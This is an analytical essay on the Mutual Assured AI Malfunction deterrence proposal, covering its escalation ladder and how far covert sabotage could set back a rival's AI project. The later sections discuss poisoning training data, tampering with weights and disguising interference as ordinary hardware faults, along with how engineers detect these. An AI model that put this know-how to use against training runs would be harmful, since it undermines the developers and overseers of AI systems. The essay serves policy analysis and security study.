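# Covert sabotage before open attack in the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction proposal

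## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states that are developing advanced artificial intelligence. A state that tries to gain lasting dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, by means ranging from hidden tampering to missile strikes on datacenters. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the idea in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data. Besides deterrence, their strategy includes keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and strengthening a country's own economy and armed forces.

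Hendrycks explained the timing in a podcast interview that month, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025). Models trained to reason were improving quickly at software engineering and science, and he wanted policymakers to have a strategy ready when they noticed this progress. China had also drawn close to the United States, which he thought undermined the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendation of a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence first. Such a plan assumes a comfortable lead. Hendrycks and his co-authors object that it also assumes China would do nothing while the United States filled a desert compound with chips in full view of satellites.

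The idea of attacking datacenters predates the proposal. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the proposal with a 2023 op-ed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose signatories would be willing to bomb a rogue datacenter to enforce it. Hendrycks and colleagues think states can begin without such a treaty, because it is enough for governments to recognize the position they are in.

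### Why a rival's superintelligence alarms other states

Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a state builds it and loses control, the system endangers everyone, including countries that had no part in the project. If the state keeps control, it can speed up every kind of weapons research and decide whether its rivals survive. Rivals are worse off either way, so they have a reason to interfere before the system is built, even if they don't know whether anyone could control it.

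One commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the forum post in which Hendrycks announced the paper, thought the proposal's big selling point was that even a government that dismisses the risk of runaway AI can fear a rival's obedient AI. But the government must believe that superintelligence is possible, and another commenter doubted that Beijing would. That commenter thought China would put more money into DeepSeek, its leading AI developer, rather than risk war over something that might never arrive.

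In the controlled case, the rival fears a *strategic monopoly*, meaning one state's complete dominance over every other state. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from a lesser advantage that would let a state coerce others but leave their nuclear deterrents intact. A monopoly would have to defeat those deterrents too. The possible routes they list include sensing that reveals where nuclear submarines are, AI that locates mobile missile launchers, and effective missile defense. Hendrycks concedes in the post that this is a high bar. The argument doesn't depend on a state being certain to clear it, though, because a government that thinks a rival has a fair chance of doing so may already feel it can't wait.

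How long a state could safely wait depends on *intelligence recursion*, the paper's name for fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors. In the paper's example, a single AI does world-class AI research at about 100 times human pace, and its owner makes 10,000 copies. Together, the copies would do the work of a million researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues suppose that this might speed up progress only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year.

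Recursion increases both dangers in the dilemma. Hendrycks and colleagues think a recursion run at full speed would probably lead to loss of control, because nobody can safely rehearse its later stages. If control does hold, a modest lead could become enormous before rivals have time to respond. Rivals therefore have reason to step in when a recursion starts, rather than wait for the finished superintelligence.

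Sabotage also needs a target. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialized chips, and because the chips working on one run must constantly exchange results, developers tend to pack them together in large datacenters with enough power and cooling to run them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power that goes into a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. If that relationship holds, a state can't easily build a leading model in a small hidden facility, and a large one is hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff.

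Datacenters are only relatively concentrated, however. A commenter on Hendrycks's post counted dozens of major campuses under several somewhat independent vendors. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that AI development currently depends on huge numbers of chips, but that this could change. If it does, rivals may no longer be able to see each other's projects or interfere with them. Without those abilities, MAIM would have no basis, whatever governments had told each other beforehand.

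### The vocabulary of deterrence

Several terms from security studies recur in the debate, and a good deal of the disagreement turns on them.

*Deterrence by denial* discourages an action by making it likely to fail. A government will hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a training project if it expects rivals to ruin the project before completion. *Deterrence by punishment* discourages an action by threatening harm beyond the failure itself. Hendrycks said in the interview with Frazier and colleagues that China could take down an American power grid without great difficulty, but holds back because the United States would probably do the same in return.

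A *red line* is the point in a rival's AI development at which a state would respond with sabotage. A government might announce that it will act once a rival hands AI research over entirely to AI systems. This is an intelligence recursion, the proposal's main example of a red line, though governments could well disagree about when one has begun.

*Attribution* means establishing who carried out an attack, with strong enough evidence for a government to act on. For example, investigators who find hostile code in a datacenter's cooling system still have to show who planted it before a government will retaliate.

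A *covert* act hides who did it, as when a power station explodes and nobody admits responsibility. A *clandestine* act hides that it happened at all, as when someone alters training data and the engineers blame the disappointing model on their own mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues use "covert sabotage" for both, but most of their examples are clandestine. They point out that training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so sabotage can pass for an ordinary failure. They call sabotage "overt" once the victim can recognize it as an attack. An unclaimed explosion therefore counts as overt, even though its sponsor stays hidden.

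### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side keeps enough weapons safe from a first strike to destroy the attacker afterwards. MAD deters attack purely through the threat of punishment. Firing back wouldn't save any of a country's own people, so the missiles it would fire in reply are useful only if the other side knows beforehand that they would come.

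MAIM works mainly by denial. Rivals act to stop the project while it is still under way, before anyone completes it. Punishment appears at the far end of the proposal's list of actions, which allows for threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Because MAIM calls for acting earlier than MAD does, its trigger is a judgement about what a rival's research will soon produce, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A state that has to carry out its nuclear threat has already lost nearly everything, which is why strategists worried for decades about whether anyone would believe such threats. A state that spoils a rival's training run might come out ahead if the rival doesn't escalate, which makes the threat easier to believe but also more tempting to carry out. So one can't assume that MAIM's threat would never be carried out, as MAD's never has been.

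It also lacks MAD's certainty. Another commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* points out that no first strike can reach every silo and submarine, so each side knows that retaliation will come, whereas a would-be saboteur may find that the rival's cybersecurity has become too good or that the rival no longer needs all its datacenters. Hendrycks and colleagues respond by proposing that states agree not to fortify their datacenters, so that they stay vulnerable. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their own defenses so that neither would feel safe enough to strike first. Hendrycks likewise puts security against terrorists and insiders ahead of security against a superpower, which he considers daunting and less crucial. This is an odd combination to aim for, since security, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes it, has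 to be strong enough to keep models from non-state groups but weak enough for rival governments to look in and interfere.

The nuclear episodes most similar to MAIM happened before the nuclear standoff stabilized. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's nuclear program. Hendrycks and colleagues cite both as evidence that fear of a rival's sudden rise pushes people toward measures they would otherwise reject. The episodes support that claim, but the Soviet Union and China both got the bomb, so they also show governments considering preventive action and then declining to take it. A supporter of MAIM can answer that sabotaging a datacenter is a much smaller step than bombing a country, and that today's governments have more covert tools.

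Hendrycks draws the analogy only loosely. He told Frazier that he uses the acronym largely to allude to MAD, and that he means shared vulnerability, which he also sees in financial systems and critical infrastructure. MAIM would supplement nuclear deterrence rather than replace it, and a large part of its purpose is to protect nuclear deterrence from a rival equipped with AI.

### A prediction and a recommendation

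Hendrycks and colleagues claim that states will move to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence. They also claim that states should keep this condition stable through measures such as spelling out in advance how they would escalate, building datacenters far from cities and allowing inspections. The first claim is descriptive and the second normative. They are easy to confuse, but the paper covers them in separate sections, "MAIM Is the Default Regime" and "How to Maintain a MAIM Regime".

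A reader can accept either claim without the other. Someone might agree that China would sabotage an American project but conclude that the United States should harden its datacenters as fast as it can. A reader could also doubt that any government thinks this way yet and still want governments to start.

The descriptive claim is stronger in some places than in others. In the abstract, Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the TIME opinion article that accompanied the release, says more tentatively that states "may soon enter" such a dynamic. In the interview, Hendrycks said that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he wasn't claiming China currently thinks in these terms. The most charitable reading, and probably the right one, is that rivals could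 already damage each other's projects, but that this threat won't deter anyone until leaders believe both that superintelligence is near and that their rivals believe it too.

This reading also offers an answer to a question from the writer Robert Wright, which a reader of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* passed on: if sabotage is rational, the time for it is now or last year, so why has nobody seen any? The relevant governments may not be convinced yet, or clandestine sabotage may have succeeded and left nothing to see. Both explanations are hard to test, and for now the prediction rests on reasoning about what states would want rather than on anything they have done.

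The moderator who promoted Hendrycks's forum post praised its candor but complained that the paper kept presenting outcomes its authors wanted as inevitable, in what looked like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. The complaint has some merit, because deterrence depends on what people expect. Telling governments that sabotage is coming is a way to bring MAIM about, and a forecast that helps cause its own outcome is hard to judge. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later separated the prediction from the proposal more clearly. In September, they wrote in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten sabotage in any case, and that the right stabilizing measures could turn that impulse into a working system of deterrence.

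### From sabotage to the threat of sabotage

The wording of the proposal changed within weeks of its release. In the executive summary that Hendrycks posted in March 2025, states seeking to secure their survival "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the revision of 14 April, the same states "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The revision replaces preventive sabotage with the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. It also narrows the target from "competing" projects, which could include any rival's ordinary commercial work, to "destabilizing" projects, which have to endanger other states.

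This looks more like a clarification than a change of mind. The TIME article had already used the phrase "threatening sabotage" in the week of release, and Hendrycks had used "conditional threat of sabotage" in the 20 March interview. The revision was also incomplete. The abstract of the April version still describes a bid for dominance as "met with preventive sabotage by rivals", and the main text still describes states as acting to disable threatening projects rather than waiting. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's website describes the same bid as "met with the threat of preventive sabotage".

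The difference matters a great deal for a strategy that begins in secret. If sabotage is the plan, it succeeds by causing delay and works best when the victim never finds out. A threat of sabotage succeeds when nobody has to carry it out, so the rival must know about it beforehand. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this. They write that for deterrence to hold, each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, so that each knows of it, knows that the other knows, and so on. Hidden tampering fits the March sentence. It is harder to reconcile with the April one, because a government would have to deter its rival with a capability whose use the rival is not supposed to notice.

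## The order of escalation and the case for starting in secret

An escalation ladder is a list of hostile steps in order of severity. Nuclear rivals mapped out these steps so that neither would mistake a limited move for the start of an all-out war. The ladder that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose for AI runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes to wider hostilities. A state that follows it hides its attacks at first and attacks openly only if covert methods fall short. One commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* saw the ladder as a crucial difference between the proposal and Yudkowsky's 2023 op-ed, which didn't mention one.

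### The five rungs

Hendrycks and colleagues name the main targets and loosely describe what would lead a state to move to the next step of escalation. How much of the damage the victim can reverse depends on the target.

| Rung | Target | Visibility | Reversibility | What would prompt the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Information about a rival's projects and staff | Secret, if it goes well | Nothing breaks, but the rival can't take the information back | Spies find a project that looks destabilizing |
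| Covert sabotage, including theft of model weights | Training data, the training process, the model itself, chip factories | Looks like an ordinary fault, or like nothing | Engineers can often restart from a saved copy; stolen weights stay stolen | Hidden methods prove too limited |
| Overt cyberattack | Datacenter cooling, nearby power plants | Plainly an attack, though perhaps not plainly whose | Operators can restart systems but must replace damaged equipment | Cyberattacks fail to stop the project |
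| Kinetic strike | Datacenters or power plants | Unmistakable | Rebuilding is slow, and deaths are permanent | Circumstances become dire |
| Wider hostilities | Assets unrelated to AI | Unmistakable | Varies, and may be nil | The conflict passes to existing military ladders |

Espionage is on the ladder because a saboteur has to know what to attack. It isn't itself a *maiming attack*, the proposal's term for any attack meant to disable or slow a rival's AI project. Governments also don't have to make a special decision to start spying. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology, and military hackers prepare attacks on it, even when little is at stake. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks described American AI as "basically an open book" to China. If he is right, China may have been on this bottom rung for some time, whatever its leaders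 think about superintelligence.

Covert sabotage is the first step in the escalation that does damage. Insiders or hackers interfere with the training data, the training process or the model's *weights*, which are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute its answers. The model then performs worse than its developer expected. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program.

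Their example also puts the theft of weights on this rung, though theft is a strange kind of sabotage, since the victim still has the model and loses only its lead. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reasons that if China could keep stealing American weights even during an intelligence recursion, a large gap might never open up, and China would have no need to attack. He also gives the counterargument that China has fewer chips and might fall behind even with the same models. Theft does not reduce the other danger, a rival losing control of its AI, because it only gives a second state a copy of the dangerous system.

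An overt cyberattack targets infrastructure whose failure would be obvious, such as the power plant next to a datacenter. A kinetic strike physically destroys the datacenter or the plant, for example with missiles or drones. Hendrycks and colleagues think some leaders may contemplate such a strike but that it is "likely unnecessary". At the top of the escalation ladder, a state threatens targets unrelated to AI, such as the rival's ports, and so moves from denial to punishment.

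### How firm the order is

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly describe a likely order of escalation rather than prescribe one. They label their diagram of the ladder an example, and they write that states "may" take each further step. Their only firm demand is that AI powers clarify the ladder to each other, which governments could still do if they agreed on a different ladder.

Other writers arrange the steps differently. Delaney's list starts with cyberattacks, hidden or not, then moves to physical sabotage by agents whose sponsor stays hidden, assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes and finally nuclear weapons. He thinks the steps become much less likely as the list goes on. His list allows a state to conceal its role in some physical attacks, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues have secrecy end before physical attacks begin. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* counts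 the destruction of chip supply chains among the extreme cases. It also allows that countries may not need to take any of these steps, because the threat alone could lead them to police themselves.

When Schmidt presented the idea at a Washington technology expo in June 2025, he seems to have gone straight to bombing. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war* (Goldman, 2025) reported his scenario, in which a rival only about six months behind the United States realizes that accelerating progress will leave it behind for good, and so has to consider bombing its opponent's datacenters. He may have simplified the five rungs of escalation to fit a keynote, but someone who knew only this version would take MAIM to be a threat of airstrikes.

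The conditions for escalating are vague and mostly concern the attacker's own success. A state turns to open cyberattack when subtle methods prove too constraining, and to strikes if cyberattacks falter. Neither condition requires the rival to have done anything worse than before. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a different basis for escalation, in which states tie their threats to especially risky activities, such as a recursion, and signal in advance which situations would bring more severe sabotage.

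These two ways of deciding when to escalate can lead to different decisions. Suppose a state secretly spoils a training run, and the rival blames a bug and trains the model again. The sabotage has failed, which is a reason to try something stronger, but the rival hasn't crossed any new line. It doesn't know that it ignored a warning, so the stronger attack would seem unprovoked.

A state might also have to use the top rung early. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. David Abecassis of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds this circular, because a state can't enforce a red line without monitoring it, and can't monitor it until the inspections are in place. He argues that the state would therefore have to threaten targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI work, possibly including targets outside AI. It would then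 be starting near what Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a last resort. Abecassis thinks such a threat would be unprecedented and needs more research.

### Why begin covertly

The covert-first order combines a preference for hidden attacks over open ones with a preference for cyberattacks over physical ones. Most arguments for it support only one of these preferences.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend secrecy mainly by arguing that the unpredictability of AI training makes sabotage hard to detect. Engineers have no precise expectation to check a disappointing model against. Hardware faults are also routine when many thousands of chips run for months, so an interruption isn't suspicious in itself.

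Superintelligence Strategy also predicts little diplomatic fallout from covert sabotage, because it leaves no visible signs. A government that doesn't know about an attack won't protest, and its public won't demand retaliation. This is an advantage over an open attack as long as the sabotage stays secret.

The proposal favors cyberattacks over physical attacks on the grounds that physical strikes are probably unnecessary. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he wanted a deterrent to be credible but minimally escalatory, and that a state could disable the power plant that supplies a datacenter without a physical strike. That is a good reason to keep missiles for last but a weak reason for secrecy, since people would notice the sudden loss of a power plant.

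Delaney adds that cyberattacks are already normal between rival states, while a physical strike on another country's civilian AI project would fall far outside current rules of engagement. In the case he considers, a Chinese attack on the United States, Americans might also mistake a conventional missile strike on a datacenter for a nuclear one, because China doesn't appear to have long-range missiles that the United States would know to be non-nuclear.

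Abecassis also gives reasons for escalating gradually. Small early steps give the rival a chance to back down. They also let an attacker who doesn't know how well milder methods work find out whether stronger ones are needed. And he thinks gradual escalation may make the threat of an open attack more credible. A rival may doubt that a state would take the serious diplomatic and military risks of an open attack, but the threat is easier to believe from a state that has already taken several smaller steps.

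Delaney makes a similar case with China as the attacker. Even if the two governments never agreed on red lines, early cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage could show the United States where China's were and leave time to negotiate before a war. They would also show that China was serious, which words might not do, because many of its past "final warnings" came to little. Hendrycks and Khoja had made much the same argument in September 2025, writing that escalating interventions "communicate rising discomfort" and that early ones can serve as a message when other communication has failed.

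All of these are reasons to start small, which a state can do openly. Some even count against secrecy, since a rival that never notices an attack has no reason to back down. The remaining reasons for secrecy are that training provides cover for an attack and that hiding it spares the attacker diplomatic trouble. Both are good reasons if the aim is to delay a rival with little effort or risk, but they are much weaker if the aim is to change the rival's mind.

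### Measures to keep the ladder stable

Several of the proposal's stabilizing measures are meant to keep a conflict on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. The most direct is to explain the ladder before a crisis. A state whose datacenter suddenly loses power might think an invasion is about to begin, but if its rival has already said it would respond to a recursion this way, the state has a less alarming explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues add that such clarity is of little use if rogue regimes or extremists obtain large numbers of AI chips, because the ladder only restrains governments that weigh consequences.

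Hendrycks and Khoja want states to keep discussing red lines as the technology changes, but they also defend some ambiguity. Their example is that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems interested in finding out exactly where the limit is. This is a fair example of a vague threat that deters. But power plants are critical infrastructure, so an attack that Hendrycks and colleagues place in the middle of their escalation ladder could be close to the top of the victim's.

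The proposal also recommends that states develop more kinds of cyberattack. A government with only missiles would have to choose between using them and doing nothing, and with superintelligence at stake it might well use them. A wider range of cyberattacks would give it quieter ways to disrupt a project. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks recommended that the United States prepare such attacks and improve its spying on foreign projects, so that it wouldn't have to resort to more hostile measures. Delaney suggests contingency plans for much the same reason. Leaders may suddenly decide to halt a rival's project, and they will then have to choose from whatever options are ready.

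Building datacenters far from cities would make several rungs of the escalation ladder less dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to placing missile silos away from large populations. In the interview, Hendrycks was thinking partly of electricity. If the plant that powers a datacenter also powers a city, an attack on the plant cuts off people who have nothing to do with AI, and their government will be angrier. Remote siting therefore matters for cyberattacks as well as missiles. Delaney would also keep datacenters apart from critical military facilities, to lower the risk of escalation. The drawback of remote siting is that if a strike would kill few people, a leader has one less reason to try everything else before bombing.

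The agreement not to fortify datacenters probably does the most to preserve the order of escalation, because strong security would keep out spies and hackers but wouldn't stop a missile. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favor MAIM shouldn't pursue security level 5, the top of a five-level scale, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. If cyberattacks still work, a rival is less likely to turn to physical strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

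It may be hard to hold security at the chosen level. One commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* expected ordinary security work to turn gradually into full fortification. This matters more because hardening can itself escalate a conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja think that if a rival hardens its project and refuses transparency and negotiation despite milder escalations, other states will have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". Yet a company worried only about thieves would want many of the same protections. Other states would have to distinguish the two cases by the refusal to negotiate, and a government may have its own reasons for refusing to negotiate with a state that has just attacked it.

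### Open readiness, hidden attacks

The proposal calls for a clear escalation ladder and also praises attacks that leave few signs, two aims that are hard to combine. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to maim rival AI projects to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly. But a hidden attack works because the victim mistakes it for a bug or bad luck.

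*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM can slow AI development without escalation only if the people in charge believe that pressing ahead carries a substantial risk of maiming or military escalation. A perfectly hidden attack gives them no reason to believe this. To give them a reason, the attacker would have to give up some of the secrecy that made the attack attractive.

As a partial solution, a government could announce that it will sabotage any intelligence recursion and explain which kinds of action it would take, and in what order, but never confirm or explain a particular operation. Governments already treat espionage in roughly this way, acknowledging that they have intelligence agencies without disclosing their current operations.

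Under such a policy, a state that began a recursion would expect interference but couldn't tell which of its failures were sabotage. The deterrent would come from the announcement, and the hidden attacks would only have to cause delay. This fits the Center for AI Safety's suggestion that the threat of intervention could be enough by itself, and Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state whether or not anyone can trace the attack.

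## How far covert sabotage can set back an AI project

The delay a hidden attack causes depends mostly on how long the victim takes to notice it. AI developers expect training to break down, so they save their work often and are practiced at restarting. An attack they notice at once delays them little more than an ordinary fault does.

### How developers monitor, save and restart a run

Training is a long series of steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of data, and thousands of GPUs (the chips that most developers use) jointly compute a small adjustment to its weights. Engineers monitor the chips' speed and the *loss*, a measure of the model's errors that should fall gradually. The system periodically saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model from which the run can restart. After a crash, engineers replace the faulty machine, load the last checkpoint and repeat the steps completed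 since then. *PHOENIX* (2026), which proposes a faster way to recover, expresses the repeated work as the number of those steps multiplied by the time each one takes.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has automated most of the work of finding and recovering from faults in training runs. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that a fault with a clear error message typically takes about a minute to detect and another 2 to 15 minutes to trace to a machine. Developers often save a checkpoint every 30 minutes or every 100 steps, but ByteDance's system can save one after every step while slowing training by less than 0.9 percent. Engineers keep editing the training code during a run and sometimes introduce bugs, so the system can also undo recent changes. One three-month run on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97 percent of its time on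 productive training.

A chip can compute a wrong number without giving an error message, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. Because the chips training a model combine their results at every step, one wrong value can spread through the whole model. Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines that caused one such case.

Engineers at Meta had similar trouble. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, traced 37 interruptions involving numerical errors to seven machines, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one of them, 32 neighboring values out of two trillion had suddenly become enormous. Numerical errors like these are probably the natural faults most similar to covert sabotage. Because the engineers could find so few bad values, the case suggests that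 hiding an attack from them is hard, although smaller jumps would be harder to find.

### The arithmetic of delay

An ordinary crash is cheap because engineers know when it happened and can trust everything they saved before it. After hidden sabotage they have to work out when it began and throw away all the training since. A simple formula gives the cost:

delay = training since the last clean checkpoint + investigation time

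Suppose engineers discover the sabotage 20 days after it began, and their last clean checkpoint (one saved before the sabotage) dates from the day before it started. They lose 21 days of training. If they also stop the run for 10 days to investigate, the total delay is 31 days. With the same investigation, the delay would be 12 days if they discovered the sabotage after one day, and 71 days if they discovered it after 60.

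In estimating how likely MAIM is, Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it delays American AI development by at least six months. If each successful attack caused a 31-day delay, that would take about six of them. Later attacks would probably be harder, since by the second one the developer would know that somebody was interfering and would check its data, code and staff more carefully.

The formula is rough. It overstates the delay if the developer keeps some of its chips busy during the investigation, and understates it if no clean copy survives. In September 2024, an engineer at a Beijing technology company deleted 89 terabytes of files belonging to the company's AI game department. Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, according to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026). By then the department had lost training material collected over years and models it had built itself,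 and its projects stopped while staff tried to recover the data. Prosecutors concluded that he had wanted storage space for an outsider's model, so this wasn't an attempt at sabotage, but it shows that quick discovery helps little when the missing files are needed for a restart.

Hendrycks and colleagues envisage sabotage that nobody ever detects. The developer then wastes a whole training run on a disappointing model and may spend months looking for the fault in its own methods. Two undetected attacks on three-month runs could cause a six-month delay by themselves. The delay that covert sabotage can cause therefore depends on whether tampering can stay hidden for months in a system that engineers watch all day.

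### Ordinary faults as cover

Large training runs have enough faults that one more could go unnoticed. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports failures on a small cluster and cites Meta's figures for Llama 3, a language model from 2024. Salpekar and colleagues give newer figures from Meta for larger runs. The daily averages below are calculated from the reported numbers.

| Source | GPUs | Reported failures | Average per day |
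|---|---|---|---|
| *From Detection to Recovery*, own cluster | 504 | 17 in 55 days | 0.3 |
| *From Detection to Recovery*, citing Meta on Llama 3 | Up to 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 8 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 9, if each server holds eight GPUs |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 80 |

The last figure is the least certain. Salpekar and colleagues call it an estimate in one passage and production data in another, and it is nearly three times what their rate for 32,000 GPUs implies. Silent corruption is much rarer than failures overall. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that silent corruption occurred every week or two while the company trained its Gemini models, and Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it.

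All this noise may give a saboteur less cover than expected. On the job with 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues sorted 678 interruptions by cause and listed only seven, about 1 percent, as unknown. Engineers could still mistake an attack for faulty memory or a bad cable, and the published figures wouldn't show the error. ByteDance's experience suggests more cover for an attacker. Wan and colleagues found that hardware, code and data problems can produce the same symptom, and that engineers have trouble telling which is to blame when a failure follows a code change.

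For testing, Meta's engineers can also switch off the random elements of training, run the same training several times on a single machine, and check that the saved results are identical. This helps them find machines that compute incorrectly. It doesn't tell them how good the finished model should have been, so they could still blame a disappointing model on bad luck.

Sabotage that only makes chips fail more often, which Hendrycks and colleagues include on their example ladder, would do limited damage. With conventional methods, a run on 100,000 GPUs stalls for about 10 of every 18 minutes, so it trains only 44 percent of the time. Salpekar and colleagues raised that share to 80 percent by redesigning the system so that the healthy parts of the cluster keep training while a failed part recovers. If a saboteur doubled the number of failures on the improved system, the lost time would rise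 from about 20 to about 40 percent, and a six-month run would take eight months. That is a substantial delay, but engineers who count and classify their failures would surely notice the increase. Meta also had good commercial reasons to make its training more tolerant of faults, so developers will probably keep weakening this kind of sabotage even if they never think about rival states.

### Stuxnet and the ByteDance intern

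Stuxnet, the proposal's model for covert sabotage, had been spreading for at least a year when security researchers identified it in June 2010. Abecassis of MIRI writes that it probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. How long it delayed Iran is still disputed, with estimates ranging from almost no time to about two years, and Iran kept enriching uranium throughout.

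Stuxnet could lead readers to overestimate or underestimate how far sabotage can set back an AI project. Iran had to replace its broken centrifuges, whereas an AI developer with a clean checkpoint can load it. But the developer may not realize that a mediocre model is broken, while a broken centrifuge is easy to recognize.

ByteDance offers a closer precedent. In an internal memo of November 2024, the company accused a former intern, Tian Keyu, of tampering with code to disrupt model training because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. SHINE's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* reports the company's claim that the interference took place in June and July 2024 and affected a single research project. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan but dismissed online claims of losses in the tens of millions of dollars as gross exaggerations. According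 to 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, it said the same of a rumor that the attack had affected 8,000 GPUs.

On a podcast in October 2026, Tian admitted stopping or freezing another intern's programs, but only about five times in roughly ten days, and said he did it because that intern kept stopping other people's work. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that former colleagues responded in a document, saying the disruption lasted four months. They say it began with a research project on fewer than 100 GPUs and then moved to Goku, a larger project to build a video-generation model. They also say that Tian took part in the meetings where the team tried to work out what was wrong.

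The colleagues say they discovered the tampering by chance on 30 July 2024, when one of them noticed altered code on a machine while they were looking into another failed run. The login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it, and the next day the team found more suspicious files in Tian's personal directory. A court later ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the claim for 8 million. ByteDance has appealed.

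If the colleagues are right, tampering passed for ordinary faults for four months at a company whose engineers publish research on detecting such faults. Even in ByteDance's version, it could have done so for several weeks. That is good evidence that an insider can disguise sabotage as ordinary faults, particularly an insider who hears what everyone else suspects. It is weaker evidence about how much a foreign government could achieve against a leading model, because these were smaller research projects and may have had less monitoring. The disruption may also have delayed the work by less than four months, since the team continued to work between failures. If Tian's account is right, the case provides very little evidence about whether sabotage can stay hidden for long.

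### Delay without denial

Abecassis argues that sabotage would probably delay a rival's AI project but not prevent it from reaching superintelligence. He expects developers to notice interference long before a training run is complete, because they track the model's performance closely. If they are slow to notice, they can still return to the last good version. He thinks a Stuxnet-like attack on the chips themselves would be difficult because the hardware varies and several organizations operate it. Those organizations would probably discover the attack and stop it, if necessary by turning off the power, before it reached most of the machines. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, sabotage slowed both sides' projects but stopped neither.

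Wildeford and Delaney are similarly doubtful in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They point out that cyberattacks alone may not completely prevent AI development, and that a developer who loses a facility can rebuild it or train elsewhere.

Delay may still be enough for a saboteur if the rival's lead is small. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. If the gap stayed that small, six successes like the one in the example would let China catch up. The same attacks would do more damage during an intelligence recursion. With research running at ten times its normal speed, a month's interruption would lose ten months of ordinary progress. Hendrycks expects a recursion to last for months, which would leave time for several attempts.

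Catching up with a rival, like stealing its model weights, protects a state only against being dominated. If the state fears that its rival will lose control of the system, sabotage only delays the catastrophe unless somebody uses the time to make the technology safe or to negotiate. Until then, the state would have to keep sabotaging the project for as long as the rival kept trying.

### When a state would race anyway

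Sabotage that only causes delay may still deter a state if the delay makes the project not worth starting. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the research organization RAND, doubt that it would. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that halting AI development leaves a state essentially as badly off as suffering a maiming attack, because it loses the program either way. Such a government might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

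Their argument is easy to put into symbols. Let V be the value of the prize, C the cost of the project and q the chance that sabotage succeeds. A state that halts spends nothing and wins nothing. A state that races spends C and wins V only if the sabotage fails, which has a chance of 1 − q. If denial is the only threat, racing pays on average when

(1 − q)V > C

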